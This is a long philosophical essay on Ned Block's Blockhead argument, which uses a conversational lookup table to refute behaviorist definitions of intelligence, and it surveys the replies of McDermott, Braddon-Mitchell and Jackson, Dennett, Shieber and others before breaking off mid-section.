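# Ned Block's Blockhead argument against behavioral tests of intelligence

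## What did Block argue, and against whom?

Blockhead is an imaginary computer that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous store of conversations that people wrote beforehand. The philosopher Ned Block described it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to refute behaviorism about intelligence, the view that to be intelligent is to behave, or be able to behave, in certain ways. The machine's behavior meets the behaviorist's standard, but Block thinks it plainly has no intelligence. If he is right, intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behavior. "Intelligent" here means something like having thought or reason at all, not ranking above other people, as on an IQ test.

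Gilbert Ryle defended behaviorism in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), arguing that when we judge a performance intelligent, we are inquiring into capacities, skills and habits, not causes. Philosophers who were not behaviorists often agreed on this point. Michael Dummett wrote in 1976 that a robot that behaved in the ways essential to a speaker would have as good a claim as any human to an implicit grasp of the language, however different its internal mechanisms. Block thought this view was also popular in artificial intelligence research.

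### The Turing Test and its repairs

Block based his target on the Turing Test, in which a judge converses in typed text for a fixed time, an hour in Block's version, and tries to tell a machine from a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. The computer tries to make the judge identify them wrongly, and the person tries to help the judge. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates this prediction from the test itself, since the time and the pass mark can be changed.

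Turing may never have meant the test as a definition of intelligence. Jack Copeland's introduction to Turing's paper points out that Turing spoke only of a "criterion" for thinking, and said in 1952 that he was not trying to give a definition. Turing also allowed that a machine might think in its own way and fail the test. On that reading, passing is at most a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a necessary one. Block quotes the same passage and reads it the same way, but still calls Turing's view behaviorist. Block attacks a definition that other people drew from the test, and he spends the first part of his paper improving that definition.

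The crudest behaviorist definition equates being intelligent with passing a behavioral test whenever someone gives it. This makes the test infallible, so nobody could sensibly ask whether a machine had failed for some irrelevant reason. Behaviorists usually respond by defining intelligence as a disposition, or standing tendency, to pass the test. Any single result is then only evidence of that disposition, so a lucky pass or a freak failure doesn't settle whether the machine is intelligent.

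The result also depends on the judge. A sharp judge might recognize genuinely intelligent machines by their machine-like style and mark them down for it, while a gullible one might pass a machine with no mind at all. Block had a real example of the second problem in ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA imitates a psychiatrist. It scans each sentence for ranked key words, so "My father is afraid of everybody" triggers a stock reply about fathers because "father" outranks "everybody". It swaps "you" and "I" to turn a remark back into a question. It also stores earlier sentences containing "my" and brings them up again when it finds no key word. If all of this fails, it uses a line from a fallback list. The program can be written in two hundred lines of the programming language BASIC. Weizenbaum's secretary nonetheless wanted to talk to it in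 private and asked him to leave the room.

Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (1995), adds that a variant of ELIZA convinced five of ten judges that it was human at a 1991 contest in the Boston Computer Museum. Block was one of the referees, and admits that they failed to enforce the rule against tricky questions, though most of the judges knew too little about computers to ask one. The trial was small and the judges were easy to fool. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, fooling ordinary users is a much weaker feat than repeatedly surviving an interrogator who knows that one of the two respondents is a machine. But Block's argument needs only that the verdict varies with the judge's suspicion and technical knowledge, since whether a machine thinks surely does not depend on who is judging. Having the judge say whether each respondent is as intelligent as an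 average human would not help, because the definition would then explain intelligence in terms of judgments about intelligence.

The next version removes the judge and defines intelligence as the disposition to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs, including questions that nobody thinks to ask. Block doubts that anyone could define "sensible" without relying on mental notions. He calls it an enormous concession to suppose that someone has, but he grants it because he thinks the definition fails anyway.

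### Why the older objections were not enough

By 1981 philosophers had three stock objections to behaviorism, one of which came from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Suppose wanting an ice cream cone is a disposition to grasp one when someone offers it. A person who wants the cone will grasp it only if they recognize it as ice cream and have no stronger conflicting wish, such as to avoid owing a favor. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block makes the general point that a desire for a goal cannot be the disposition to do whatever leads to the goal, since the person may not know what leads to it. The behavior a mental state produces depends on the person's other mental states, which a behaviorist cannot include in the definition.

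Hilary Putnam drew the consequence by imagining perfect actors, "super-super-spartans" who feel pain but have no tendency to show it. One can also imagine pretenders who show every sign of pain but feel none. The remaining objection is that paralyzed people and brains kept alive in vats could be in pain without any of the usual dispositions to show it.

Block accepts these objections for pain, belief and desire. For intelligence, though, he thinks they show only that the disposition to act intelligently is unnecessary, not that it is insufficient. A machine might be intelligent and yet act stupid because its program makes it believe that acting intelligently is against its interests. But while someone who feels no pain can fake it, given a strong enough wish to seem in pain, it is much harder to see how something with no intelligence could appear intelligent in response to every possible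 question, however strongly it wished to. Pretending that well would seem to require intelligence.

Block then replaces the disposition with a capacity, so that the definition also covers intelligent people who cannot or will not answer sensibly. A disposition is roughly a long list of conditionals of the form "if input *i* occurs, output *o* follows". For a capacity, the conditionals also mention internal states: "if the system is in state *s* and input *i* occurs, output *o* follows". These states might include working nerves and muscles or a willingness to cooperate, and a behaviorist can describe them in physiological terms. A paralyzed person keeps the capacity to answer sensibly but can't use it. A clever person who feigns stupidity also keeps it, whatever beliefs and desires lie behind the pretense. Block calls the result the neo-Turing Test conception, which defines intelligence as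 the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs. A strict behaviorist may object that mentioning internal states already abandons behaviorism. Block welcomes the objection because he aims to show that the view fails even with this concession.

### The machine

To refute the neo-Turing Test conception, Block needed an example of something that has the whole capacity but no intelligence. A person can type only so much in an hour on a keyboard with finitely many keys, so the number of strings of sentences that fit into an hour is finite, though beyond astronomical. Suppose a team of programmers goes through these strings and keeps every one that reads as a conversation in which one party, say the one who types second, makes sense throughout. These are the sensible strings. The machine will take that party's side, and the judge on the other side may type gibberish. Even nonsense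 counts as a sensible reply if the judge has typed "Let's see you talk nonsense".

The machine that uses the list is very simple, as Block describes it:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the sensible strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one at random and types out its fourth sentence. The process continues in this way until the hour is up.

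The machine is a lookup table. It stores an output for each possible input and answers only by retrieving it. Each input is the whole conversation up to that point, so a judge who asks the same question twice can get an answer the first time and a complaint about repetition the second.

Block also gives a version that searches a tree. The programmers write one sensible reply to each possible opening remark. Under each reply they list everything the judge might type next, write one reply to each of those, and continue in the same way. A conversation is a single path from the top of the tree to the bottom. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers can imagine a definite person with a definite history. In 1981 Block used his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to a teletype and asked her to answer silly questions. In his 1995 chapter she is Aunt Bubbles. If the judge wants general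 relativity explained, she might suggest asking her nephew, the professor. She might respond to a row of x's and y's by saying that her nephew had warned her about weird messages.

A small example shows how the two versions are related. Suppose the judge can type only 10 different things at each turn, and a conversation lasts 3 turns, each consisting of one remark and one reply. The programmers need 10 replies for the first turn. Ten possible remarks can follow each of these, so the second turn needs 100 replies and the third 1,000. The tree therefore holds 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 replies. Listing the same conversations as full strings takes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 strings of six sentences each. The list stores 3,000 replies instead of 1,110 because it repeats the earlier exchanges, with each opening exchange appearing in 100 strings. Block's original list would be longer, since it contains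 every sensible reply to each remark, not just one. With two sensible replies to each remark, it would have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 strings.

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described such a device before Block did. They wrote in 1956 that a machine could in principle use a "dictionary" to look up the right response to any input, including past history. It would satisfy what they took to be Turing's definition of thinking without doing what we ordinarily call thinking. Copeland quotes the passage and names the objection after them. According to a note in the 1981 paper, Block sketched a version in 1978, and he later credited the philosopher Stephen White with finding the idea independently in 1982. The names Bertha and Bubbles did not catch on. Adam Pautz and Daniel Stoljar (2019), in their *Introduction* to a collection on Block's philosophy, credit "Blockhead" to Frank Jackson, and Block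 traces it to a 1993 paper of Jackson's. Shannon and McCarthy had made only a passing remark about a definition they found in Turing. Block formulated a much stronger definition, used the machine to refute it, and drew a positive thesis from the refutation.

### The argument and the thesis behind it

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. On the neo-Turing Test conception, anything with the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs is intelligent.
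2. The machine is possible, and it has that capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. So the neo-Turing Test conception is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise only restates the definition. A behaviorist therefore has to dispute the second or the third. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is perhaps the only reply open to anyone who holds that passing the test logically guarantees intelligence.

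"Possible" in the second premise means logically possible, that is, describable without contradiction, whether or not the laws of nature allow it. The premise also requires that the capacity be the machine's own, and Block answers the possible objection that it belongs to the programmers by comparing the machine to a two-way radio with a clever person at the other end. The radio also emits sensible replies, but it has no capacity to reply, because the person has to hear each question before answering it. The machine's programmers finished their work before the conversation began and never receive what the judge types, so the machine does all the responding. In support of the third premise, Block says that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster because it merely retrieves remarks that its programmers thought of.

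Block moves from the failure of the definition to his own thesis, psychologism, which holds that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. He first states this in a very strong form, claiming that two systems could be exactly alike in what they do and what they would do under any other inputs, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because they process information differently.

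The machine as described does not quite establish that. It always answers sensibly, but nobody has shown that it answers exactly as some real person would, and without such a person there is no matched pair. Block admits the gap, says that the result is close enough for him, and suggests a repair in which the programmers use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. The repair seems sound. If her replies were partly random, the programmers could store several and have the machine choose among them with the right odds. Besides good judgment about what makes sense, however, the programmers would also need a complete theory of one human being. The case against the neo-Turing Test conception does not depend on the repair, because that conception requires only sensible replies, which the original machine already gives.

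Many philosophers disliked psychologism because it seemed to imply that only creatures built like us can be intelligent. Block agrees that this would be "crude human chauvinism", but he uses an example about Martians to show that psychologism does not imply it. The Martians behave just like us, and we trade with them, read their journals and enjoy their films. Then psychologists from both planets discover that the underlying mechanisms differ, as if two engineers had made different design choices throughout. One engineer might build a machine that draws inferences directly from English sentences. Another might have the machine first translate the sentences into an artificial language that makes their logical form explicit, which simplifies the rules of inference but adds a translation step. Block holds that such a difference would be no reason to conclude that the Martians do not think.

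Psychologism is compatible with this because it requires only that intelligent behavior not come from at least one kind of process, the machine's kind, and leaves open how many other kinds will do. This reply answers the charge of chauvinism. But in Block's earlier telling of the Martian story, the designer can choose to use as much memory as it takes to minimize computation, and Blockhead takes that design to its limit. The Martians and the machine could therefore lie on a single scale, and Block does not say where on that scale intelligence ends.

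### From conversation to all behavior

The machine described so far only types, so a behaviorist could retreat to the view that real intelligence shows itself in everything a creature does. Block replies that the construction doesn't depend on typing. It needs only a finite number of possible inputs in a finite time, and he thinks the senses meet this condition too. His case is partly empirical. If a surface over the sense organs rounded every stimulus, turning a value of 0.111… into 0.11, neither the brain nor the behavior would change as long as the rounding was fine enough. Block doesn't pursue the details of this claim and relies instead on a point about the concept of intelligence.

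Suppose that Martian eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures, each a grid of cells that are either black or white. Nobody would call the Martians unintelligent for that reason. A grid of a given size allows only a finite number of pictures. With nine cells there are 2⁹ = 512 pictures, and 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible sequences of two. A usable eye would have vastly more cells, but the number of possible sequences in a lifetime would still be finite. So an intelligent being can have a finite number of possible experiences, and programmers could in principle list them all with a suitable movement for each, just as they catalogued the judge's remarks. A robot that looked up all its movements in this table would act as intelligently as a person in every situation.

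The robot version extends the argument to more opponents. Pautz and Stoljar explain that Block, under White's influence, later used the example against any theory on which two subjects with the same dispositions to behave must have the same psychology. They include Daniel Dennett's and Donald Davidson's accounts among the theories it refutes, though neither philosopher proposed to define intelligence by a typed conversation. Dennett ties having beliefs and desires to what an observer can usefully predict by assuming them, and Davidson ties having them to the best interpretation of what a person says and does. Pautz and Stoljar call the refutation of the original definition decisive, but it is only as strong as the second and third premises, and Dennett contested it from the start. Replying to an early version of the paper at a conference in Cincinnati in 1978, he objected that real intelligence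 has to work without the explosive growth in resources on which Block's machine depends.

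## Does the machine really lack intelligence?

Almost everyone who hears about Blockhead agrees that it has no intelligence, but their reasons differ, and a behaviorist could accept some of them.

### Echoes and simplicity

Block's most vivid reason is that the machine's wit belongs to its programmers. The machine works nothing out for itself, so if it makes a clever pun, that is because a programmer thought of that pun for that point in the conversation. Block doesn't think this reasoning implies that any machine's intelligence would belong to its designers. If engineers ever build an intelligent machine, they will presumably give it general ways of learning and solving problems, and what it works out will be its own, just as a child's intelligence is not its parents'.

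Block compares the machine to a chess player who takes on two grandmasters at once, playing Black against one and White against the other. The player waits for the first grandmaster's opening move, makes the same move against the second, uses the second's reply against the first, and so on. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other. The player looks like a genius but learned the trick from a comic book. Block concludes that a performance misleads us about the performer's intelligence to the extent that it merely echoes someone else's. The machine is like the two-way radio in that both convey other people's intelligence.

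The chess story supports less than the premise requires. Relayed moves give us no reason to think a player is good at chess, but the player might be excellent and just lazy that day. Block fills the gap in a footnote, where he says the machine is unintelligent because its responses are *mere* echoes, the product of information processing of the most elementary sort. The machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced the same table with no programmers at all. So the programmers explain why the machine seems clever, but the argument that it is unintelligent depends on the simplicity of its search.

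Block says the machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs. He suggests that richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and wishes he could say more. He defends leaving it there by arguing that we don't need a theory of life to reject a definition of life that implies paper clips are alive. That is fair as long as everyone agrees about the example, as they would about paper clips. But if an opponent denies that Blockhead is mindless, Block has little to say about what is missing.

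Block also considers the objection that humans might turn out to work the same way. He isn't sure what he would say then. Perhaps "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human heads, in which case he would have to admit that the machine is intelligent too. He compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can grant that God would then exist and remain an atheist. Likewise, Block has to claim only that people don't in fact work by searching strings, which common sense and cognitive psychology both support. It would be bizarre to suppose that someone long ago recorded both this objection and your answer to it and put them in your brain. In a footnote he takes a harder line, arguing that the meaning of "intelligence" sets a minimum requirement that string-searching fails. On that view, if we did work this way, we would not be intelligent.

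### Is the fault in the machine's behavior?

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine is unintelligent but denies that this helps Block. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behavior, so the example supports a version of behaviorism. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Turing Tests, Chinese Rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian Vagueness and Descartes*, he says we know the machine lacks intelligence because it can only reproduce answers that people gave it in advance. If they had given it stupid answers, it would have answered stupidly. The machine fools the judge only because the judge doesn't know that its linguistic capacities are limited in this way.

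Ben-Yami's argument is strongest when programmers filled the table, since anyone could have watched them do it. It is much weaker for the accidental table, because nobody gave that machine its answers. Ben-Yami could say instead that the machine would have answered stupidly if its table had contained stupid answers, but so would a person with a suitably different brain. Presumably he means that a person, unlike the machine, can go beyond what others have told them. Yet the machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge can type within the hour, including a request to say something original. Block's point is that neither its actual replies nor those it would give to other questions reveal that it is only retrieving stored answers, so we have to know how it works to find out.

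Ben-Yami rejects the older behaviorism that defines mental states by dispositions to behave, and holds only that nothing "essentially private" settles what someone thinks. Since one could open the machine and show everyone the table, he might count it as public. But then he would be accepting that facts about the inner process matter, and he would have almost no disagreement left with Block.

### What earlier thoughts do to later ones

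David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson offer a better account of what the machine lacks in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a chapter of their textbook on the philosophy of mind. They defend a form of functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what causes them and what they cause. They think Blockhead refutes only the crudest form, which requires only that each input lead to the right output. In their view, the machine lacks intelligence because its earlier states play the wrong causal role in producing its later ones.

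Suppose a judge types that her name is Maria and asks ten minutes later what it is. A person would form a memory of the name, and that memory would later produce the answer. In Blockhead's tree, the answer "Maria" was on the branches that follow her remark before she typed anything. Her remark determines only which branch the machine is on, not what the branch contains. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a recipe for roast duck that ends by sending the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The duck recipe affects what the cook does next, but someone wrote the sauce recipe independently of it.

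Thinking is different because what a person thinks now depends on the content of what they thought before. If a brain scientist uses a probe to put the crucial step of a proof into someone's head, the proof isn't evidence of that person's intelligence, because that step didn't come from their earlier thoughts in the right way. This objection doesn't depend on Blockhead's replies being fixed in advance. If determinism is true, everyone's replies are fixed in advance, and Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson don't think a few random events in the brain would make anyone more rational.

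This diagnosis gives some content to Block's "richness". It also applies to the accidental table, because it concerns how the machine runs rather than where the table came from. And it explains why the case for mindlessness seems so strong. The two authors point out that we already think someone who can find square roots only by looking them up doesn't fully understand what a square root is.

### McDermott's defense of the table

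The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that we cannot rule out that the table is intelligent. He begins with three ground rules:

1. The table must be exhaustive.
2. No team of thinking beings may have produced it by acting out all the conversations.
3. We must leave open that a computer model of the human mind could account for everything about it except conscious experience.

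McDermott insists on exhaustiveness because Block suggested saving memory with a relatively small number of trees and a bag of ELIZA-like tricks. For example, a slot storing the judge's name would let one set of branches serve for every name. McDermott thinks no short list of such tricks would make much difference to a table of this size. If programmers added enough of them, they would be doing ordinary AI research, and the result might not be trivial.

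McDermott supports his ban on actors with a series of cases, each slightly different from the last. In the first, one actor answers the judge live while pretending to be Aunt Bertha, which is plainly cheating. In the next, a huge crowd of actors records a reply to every remark the judge might make next, and the judge hears the one that fits. The actors then record replies two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole hour beforehand. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to the actors, so he treats the final table as a transmission line with a delay.

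Block can reply that at every stage before the last, the actors have to find out what the judge typed in order to know which conversations to continue. Once they have recorded the whole hour, nothing the judge types needs to reach them. Block relied on this same difference to distinguish his machine from the radio. The ban stops him from simply appealing to the programmers' wit, but it does little damage to his argument, because McDermott allows a table that comes into existence by chance and Block already holds that such a table would be unintelligent.

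The rule about computer models is largely common ground. Block allows that a machine could be intelligent, and if no program could be, nobody would need a special argument about tables. McDermott uses it to start from a program that is intelligent and turn it into a table:

1. Take a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind. It reads a remark, works out a reply from its stored beliefs, updates those beliefs and waits for the next remark.
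2. Limit its life to an hour and settle any random choices beforehand. Only a finite number of things can now happen to it.
3. List every possible first remark. For each one, do the working out now, and store the reply, the timing of each keystroke and the updated beliefs.
4. Do the same for every possible second remark in each of these cases, then for every third, until the hour runs out.
5. Discard the stored beliefs, since every effect they could have had on a reply is now in the list. What remains is a vast set of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this so far, print that". This is Block's table.

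McDermott compares these steps to the work of an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster without changing what they do. Here the rewriting makes the program enormous but leaves its replies unchanged. He sees no plausible point at which the program stops being intelligent, and concludes that if the original program has mental states, so does the table.

A much smaller program shows how a table can replace a calculation. Suppose the program adds two digits by counting. For 3 + 4, it starts at 3 and counts up four steps: 4, 5, 6, 7. Each digit has ten possible values, so there are 100 possible pairs. Someone runs the program once on every pair, records the answers in a table, and replaces the program with one that looks them up. Nobody who only asks for sums can tell the difference, but when the new program gets 3 and 4, it finds the entry for that pair and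 prints 7 without counting.

The natural reply to McDermott is that a program can behave the same after each step without processing things the same way. Suppose the programmer replaces counting with a stored sum for one pair of numbers at a time. After 40 replacements, the program looks up 40 sums and still counts for the other 60. After 100, it doesn't count at all, though no single replacement made that difference, except perhaps the last, which changed no more than the others did. Ben-Yami makes a similar point to Marshall about the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. He says that no single day ends a childhood, but many days together do. So even if McDermott is right that no one step destroys the program's intelligence, the whole series still could.

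McDermott anticipates the objection that his steps replace real thinking with mere dispositions to reply. He answers that Chisholm and Geach's objection to behaviorism loses its force when a life lasts one hour and has finitely many possible inputs, because a long enough list would cover every way a belief could show in behavior. But Block didn't need that objection, since he denied that even a complete set of capacities was enough for intelligence. McDermott therefore assumes what Block disputes, that a change which preserves all the behavior also preserves the mind. The example of compilers doesn't support this assumption, because a compiler only needs to preserve what a program does.

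Block also assumes that our first impression of the table is reliable, and McDermott has good reasons for doubting that. When we compare the machine to a person looking up square roots, we put the search routine in the person's place, but we should be comparing the whole table with a mind. Ordinary computers also look up instructions at some level, whatever program they are running. And a drawing of Block's tree is weaker evidence than it seems. Any computer that runs for an hour passes through a finite number of states, so the same tree could describe an intelligent program that works out its replies.

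All of this weakens the appeal to intuition, but it doesn't answer Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson. In the original program, earlier beliefs help to produce later ones. The rewriting works out those later beliefs in advance and keeps only the results. McDermott says that the table's states differ from the original's "in detail" but not "in kind", yet the table lacks the link between earlier and later beliefs that Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson consider essential to thought.

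McDermott's construction also has a problem. He calls the rewriting mindless, but someone has to carry out the model's working to find out how it would respond to each remark. If that working amounts to thinking when the model runs normally, it is hard to see why it wouldn't during the rewriting. The finished table would then be a record of earlier thinking, which is why McDermott rejected the actors' table. Even if he replied that the recorded thoughts are now the machine's own, the machine would have done its thinking before the conversation started, like someone reciting answers they worked out years ago. The third premise therefore seems to survive, but it needs the claim that thinking involves later thoughts developing from earlier ones, which is more than Block offered in its support.

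### The Chinese room and Block's simulators

Block's argument resembles John Searle's more famous 1980 argument. In Searle's Chinese room, someone who knows no Chinese receives questions in Chinese and follows English instructions for matching symbols to produce suitable answers. They understand neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concludes that a computer running a program is in the same position, so no program is enough for understanding. Block's target is much narrower. Shieber (2007) writes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that Block claims only that a *trivial* symbol manipulator could pass the test. A different program might pass it and be intelligent.

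Block rejects Searle's conclusion. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply* reconstructs his answer with an example. If Bill has never sold uranium to North Korea, it doesn't follow that his company hasn't. Similarly, the person in the room may not understand Chinese while the whole system, including the instructions, does. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson also treat the two cases differently. They think the system would understand Chinese if it controlled a robot that dealt with the world as a Chinese speaker does. But they think Blockhead would have no thoughts even with a robot body and a reply to everything.

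At the end of his 1981 paper, however, Block comes close to Searle. He imagines a computer that predicts what you would do by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body, and uses the result to control a robot. A second version simulates your neurons, and a third simulates your psychological mechanisms. Block suggests that all three are "arguably" unintelligent. To make this more plausible, he puts a tiny person who speaks only Chinese inside the robot's head, with a manual describing your psychology. When someone asks who your favorite philosopher is, the tiny person works out that you would make the sound "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it, without understanding the question or the answer. In a footnote, Block tries to distinguish his view from Searle's. He says that some systems run by little people would be intelligent, and that the unintelligent ones are those whose internal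 states don't affect one another the way our mental states do.

Shieber finds it hard to see how Block's claim about simulators differs in spirit from Searle's. He reports that Block told him in 2002 that the claim's hedges might make it literally true, but that it went too far. This concession affects Block's dispute with McDermott, whose series begins with a program that models Aunt Bertha's psychology, much like the last of Block's simulators. In 1981 Block could have challenged that starting point by doubting that such a program was intelligent. Now that he has softened his claim, he has more reason to grant the starting point and explain what is lost when the program is rewritten.

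## Does it matter that the machine could never be built?

Block's argument also requires the machine to be possible, and the obvious objection is that it would be too large to fit in our universe. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, because each further remark multiplies the number of conversations it has to cover.

### How large the table would be

Block roughly estimates how many strings the machine would have to store. He starts from about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, a figure that the psychologist George Miller and two colleagues published in 1960. He arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of these make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing only one reply to each remark, as in the tree version, would help a little, because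 the number of conversations would then depend only on the judge's fifty sentences, giving (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰.

Block's estimate is too low by his own rules, since the judge may type nonsense and the machine must have a reply to that too. McDermott counted what a judge could type in a single turn of up to 500 characters. With 95 characters to choose from, there are about 7.3 × 10⁹⁸⁸ strings of that length. Nearly all are gibberish, so he limited the judge to at most 85 words, mostly from a list of the 10,000 most common, with a small allowance for invented words and punctuation. That still leaves about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs. The observable universe contains only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubes one Planck length wide. The Planck length is about 10⁻³⁵ meters, and physicists doubt that anything could store information on a smaller scale. Even with one reply in every cube, the universe could not hold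 a reply to every possible opening remark. Fifty exchanges would require more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries.

Block suggests that a smaller version of the machine might be feasible. The judge could keep to Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words. The machine also wouldn't have to be perfect, because real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so his mixture of trees and ELIZA-like tricks might be good enough. Block admits that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion, and that for a long enough test the machine might be on the verge of collapsing into a black hole. He hopes that an ordinary conversation wouldn't require a machine that large.

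The smaller vocabulary saves less than one might expect, because there are still 850²⁰, or about 4 × 10⁵⁸, ways to string twenty of those words together. McDermott's objection about AI research applies to the other tricks. To let many conversations share one branch, a program has to work out what they have in common, which involves grammar, meaning and topic. McDermott says that anyone who claims to have an almost exhaustive program that avoids these problems has to produce it. His objection is also a problem for Block's third premise. The full table is Block's clearest example of a mindless machine, but it can't exist, and the more a program relies on these tricks, the less obvious it is that the program has no intelligence.

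### Why a definition can fall to an impossible machine

Block's main reply is that the machine only has to be logically possible. Behaviorists were defining intelligence, and a definition has to hold in every case we can coherently describe. Suppose someone defines a genuine banknote as one that passes every inspection. A perfect forgery would refute the definition even if no forger could ever make one, because we can coherently describe a note that passes every inspection but didn't come from the mint.

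A behaviorist could deny that the machine is logically possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this would mean rejecting the usual inference from what we can conceive to what is possible, which philosophers do dispute. But the inference is hard to reject in the case of Block's table, because anyone can make a table for three turns with ten possible remarks at each, and Block's differs from it only in size.

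Treating the neo-Turing Test conception as a background principle of scientific psychology is more promising, since such a principle might have to hold only under the actual laws of nature. Block replies that nobody has given any reason to think this principle would help psychologists, and that the record of behaviorist psychology suggests otherwise. He adds that the laws of nature may allow the machine after all. As far as he knew in 1981, physics allowed for a region where matter is infinitely divisible. In such a region, the tapes might fit inside a human head, and creatures the size of electrons could write them. Shieber answers that physics rules this out. According to the holographic principle, from work on quantum gravity, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides.

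Block has another reply that doesn't depend on how finely matter can be divided. The laws that rule out his machine concern storage and the speed of signals, so they are physical laws, not psychological ones. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, physics would be different but human psychology might be the same. There could therefore be a world with our psychological laws and Block's machine, so the neo-Turing Test conception can't be one of those laws. This argument is weakened by the possibility that a psychological generalization holds in our world precisely because physics rules out the exceptions.

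Block makes a stronger point in a footnote. Suppose that, in our world, everything with the capacity to respond sensibly is intelligent. Something should explain why the two go together, perhaps that only a certain kind of cognitive structure can produce such replies. In that case, Block argues, we should identify intelligence with the structure and not with the capacity. His objection to the definition then holds whether or not physics allows the machine, but the capacity would still be an excellent sign of intelligence.

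### Running out of time

A table written for one-hour tests is useless after an hour, so a critic might object that the machine passes only because the test has a fixed length. If the judge stopped at a random moment, the programmers wouldn't know how much to write. Block answers that people have limits too. Few could pass a test that lasted ninety years, and nobody could pass one that lasted five hundred. Even if medicine ended death from old age, accidents would still kill everyone eventually, and the programmers could make the table long enough to match the median human lifespan.

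The critic can reply that people have an unlimited capacity, which death merely interrupts. Noam Chomsky similarly says that we can understand sentences of any length, although boredom, poor memory and death stop us in practice. Block concedes that people probably have an unlimited capacity in this idealized sense and that his machine doesn't. But to say what this capacity is, the critic has to describe language mechanisms working with unlimited memory and suitable motivation, free from emotional interference. Behaviorists can't use that description, because it is about the workings of the mind.

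The critic might therefore set aside only death from natural causes and leave the mind as it is. Block replies that people might still run out of memory. If we can't erase old memories, we might lose the ability to converse after two hundred years, though we would have been intelligent until then. And if nobody can remember more than two hundred years of conversation, the programmers could perhaps write conversations that loop back to the beginning after a thousand. Or they could keep adding to the table during the test, without ever hearing what the judge says.

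These replies succeed against a behaviorist, and Block's concession does not undermine his argument, because the difference he grants is a difference in mechanism. But the replies also make his argument depend even more on mere logical possibility, because a table that covers a lifetime is vastly larger than one that covers an hour.

### Dennett's amendment

Dennett objected by defining intelligence in a way that excludes Block's table because of its size. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. In that spirit, Dennett proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs without such an explosion.

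Block replies that anyone who accepts the amendment has accepted psychologism, because it concerns how a system produces its replies. He also poses a dilemma about what averting an explosion means. If a system only has to postpone the explosion until after the test, some variant of his machine might count as intelligent. If the system must never use methods that need exponentially more resources as problems get longer, people might not count as intelligent. Like many AI programs, we may rely on methods that would explode on longer problems but work well enough on the ones we face.

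Block's point about psychologism is right, but the dilemma is weaker. The full table doesn't postpone the combinatorial explosion even past the judge's first remark, so only a variant with clever tricks could qualify, and we have seen that such a variant might not be mindless. Shieber points out that the storage in Block's machine grows exponentially, but its search time does not. He therefore requires only that a system not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. People seem to meet this condition easily, since they don't need a brain ten times larger to talk for one more sentence.

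Block also called the amendment ad hoc and warned that other mindless machines might get around it. For example, his simulator that tracks every particle in a person's body could run for a year on the same equipment it needs for an hour. Shieber defends the storage condition as a precise way to rule out memorized answers, which are what bother us about Blockhead. That seems right, but the condition doesn't rule out the simulator, which memorizes nothing. The simulator is a less convincing counterexample than Blockhead, though, because it is far from obvious that it has no intelligence.

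### What a minute of conversation can show

Shieber argues that a conversation can test whether a machine meets a condition on storage, even though storage is internal to the machine. He concedes that Block's machine is conceptually possible, and therefore that passing the Turing Test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he thinks a judge can rule out a lookup table with only a tiny chance of error.

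He takes his model from computer science, where an interactive proof is a way for one party to convince another by answering randomly chosen questions. Suppose Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines have different structures, and Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly picks one of the networks at random, scrambles its layout and asks Peter which one it came from. He can work out the answer if the structures differ, but if they are the same, the scrambled copy matches both networks and he has to guess. His chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. After enough correct answers, Victoria can be almost certain that the structures differ, although Peter has never given her an ordinary proof.

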